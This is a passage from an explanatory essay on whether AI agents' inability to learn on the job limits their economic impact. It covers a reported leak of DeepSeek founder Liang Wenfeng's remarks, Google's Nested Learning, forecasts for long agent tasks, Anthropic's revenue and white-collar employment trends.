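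DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this, as Feng (2026) notes in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. But the same newspaper had reported on the meeting a month before the leak, in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. There, Jiang (2026) cites a source who said Liang had told investors online in May that he was committed to general AI. Li and Wen (2026) obtained the record for *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them the contents were genuine. Bloomberg had not verified the posts for its report, which Fortune (2026) carried.

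The meeting almost certainly took place, and the gist of Liang's remarks is probably authentic, but his exact words are less certain. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), the English version comes from an automatic transcription that an AI then organised, and it carries a warning about errors in names and numbers.

Liang also can't know what his competitors have kept secret. And he had a reason to stress learning over data, since he told the same investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to label as much data as American companies do. Still, he was asking for money, and promising an early solution would have helped him more than admitting he had none.

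Google has published more than DeepSeek on the subject but has been equally careful. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, told an investor that his method might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that". The computer scientist Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method probably just made a model forget a little less. By Liu's standard, a continual learning system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Google's tests of Nested Learning covered neither ability and used models with at most 1.3 billion weights.

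### Long tasks and revenue

Events have gone against the strongest form of the bottleneck claim, which is that agents can't do much valuable work until they learn like employees. Greenblatt wrote in 2026 that AI could often complete massive software tasks when the results were easy to check. He measures a task's size by how long it would take a person, and expected that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time on some tasks that would take years. The weights of such an agent stay fixed throughout the task, and it relies on files, tests and notes.

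Greenblatt limited this forecast to tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Agents do much worse on mixed professional work. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, professionals wrote the tasks, and the best system finished fewer than a quarter of them, even with feedback and a second attempt.

Customers are also paying for models with frozen weights. Amodei told Patel that after Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, the company added another few billion dollars in January 2026. Patel had predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars. The revenue could arrive before the progress on continual learning, because a company that started from $10 billion, roughly Anthropic's figure for 2025, and only tripled its revenue each year would earn $270 billion after three years.

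But high revenue doesn't show that agents are replacing employees. A firm may pay for an agent that makes its programmers faster and still keep them all. Amodei distinguishes several stages that people tend to confuse. A model may write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then do 90% of engineers' whole tasks, including testing and writing memos, and then all of those tasks. He expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90% only after that. He thinks Anthropic and some of its customers had reached the first stage by early 2026.

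### White-collar employment

Employment figures measure this more directly, but they can't settle the argument about learning on the job. A fall in white-collar employment wouldn't test Patel's figure of 25%, because he assumed that progress would stop. It could also have causes other than AI, such as higher interest rates or too much hiring during the pandemic.

Even a reliable count of the jobs lost to AI wouldn't show how much the inability to learn on the job matters. Agents that lack this ability can still take over routine work, and agents that have it might leave employment unchanged if demand grew.

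A drop in hiring with few layoffs would fit Patel's argument and an ordinary slowdown equally well. Patel's argument would predict this pattern because new recruits don't know the firm yet, so an agent that never gets to know it competes with them before it competes with experienced staff. In an ordinary slowdown, companies also cut back on hiring before they dismiss people.

Comparing occupations has a similar problem. If a lack of learning on the job holds agents back, jobs with complete written records, such as programming, should shrink before jobs like video editing, where much of the knowledge is unwritten. But a program is also easier to check than an edited interview, and Amodei says his main remaining doubt about AI progress concerns work that is hard to verify. If that doubt is justified, agents would advance faster in programming even if they learned on the job as well as any employee.
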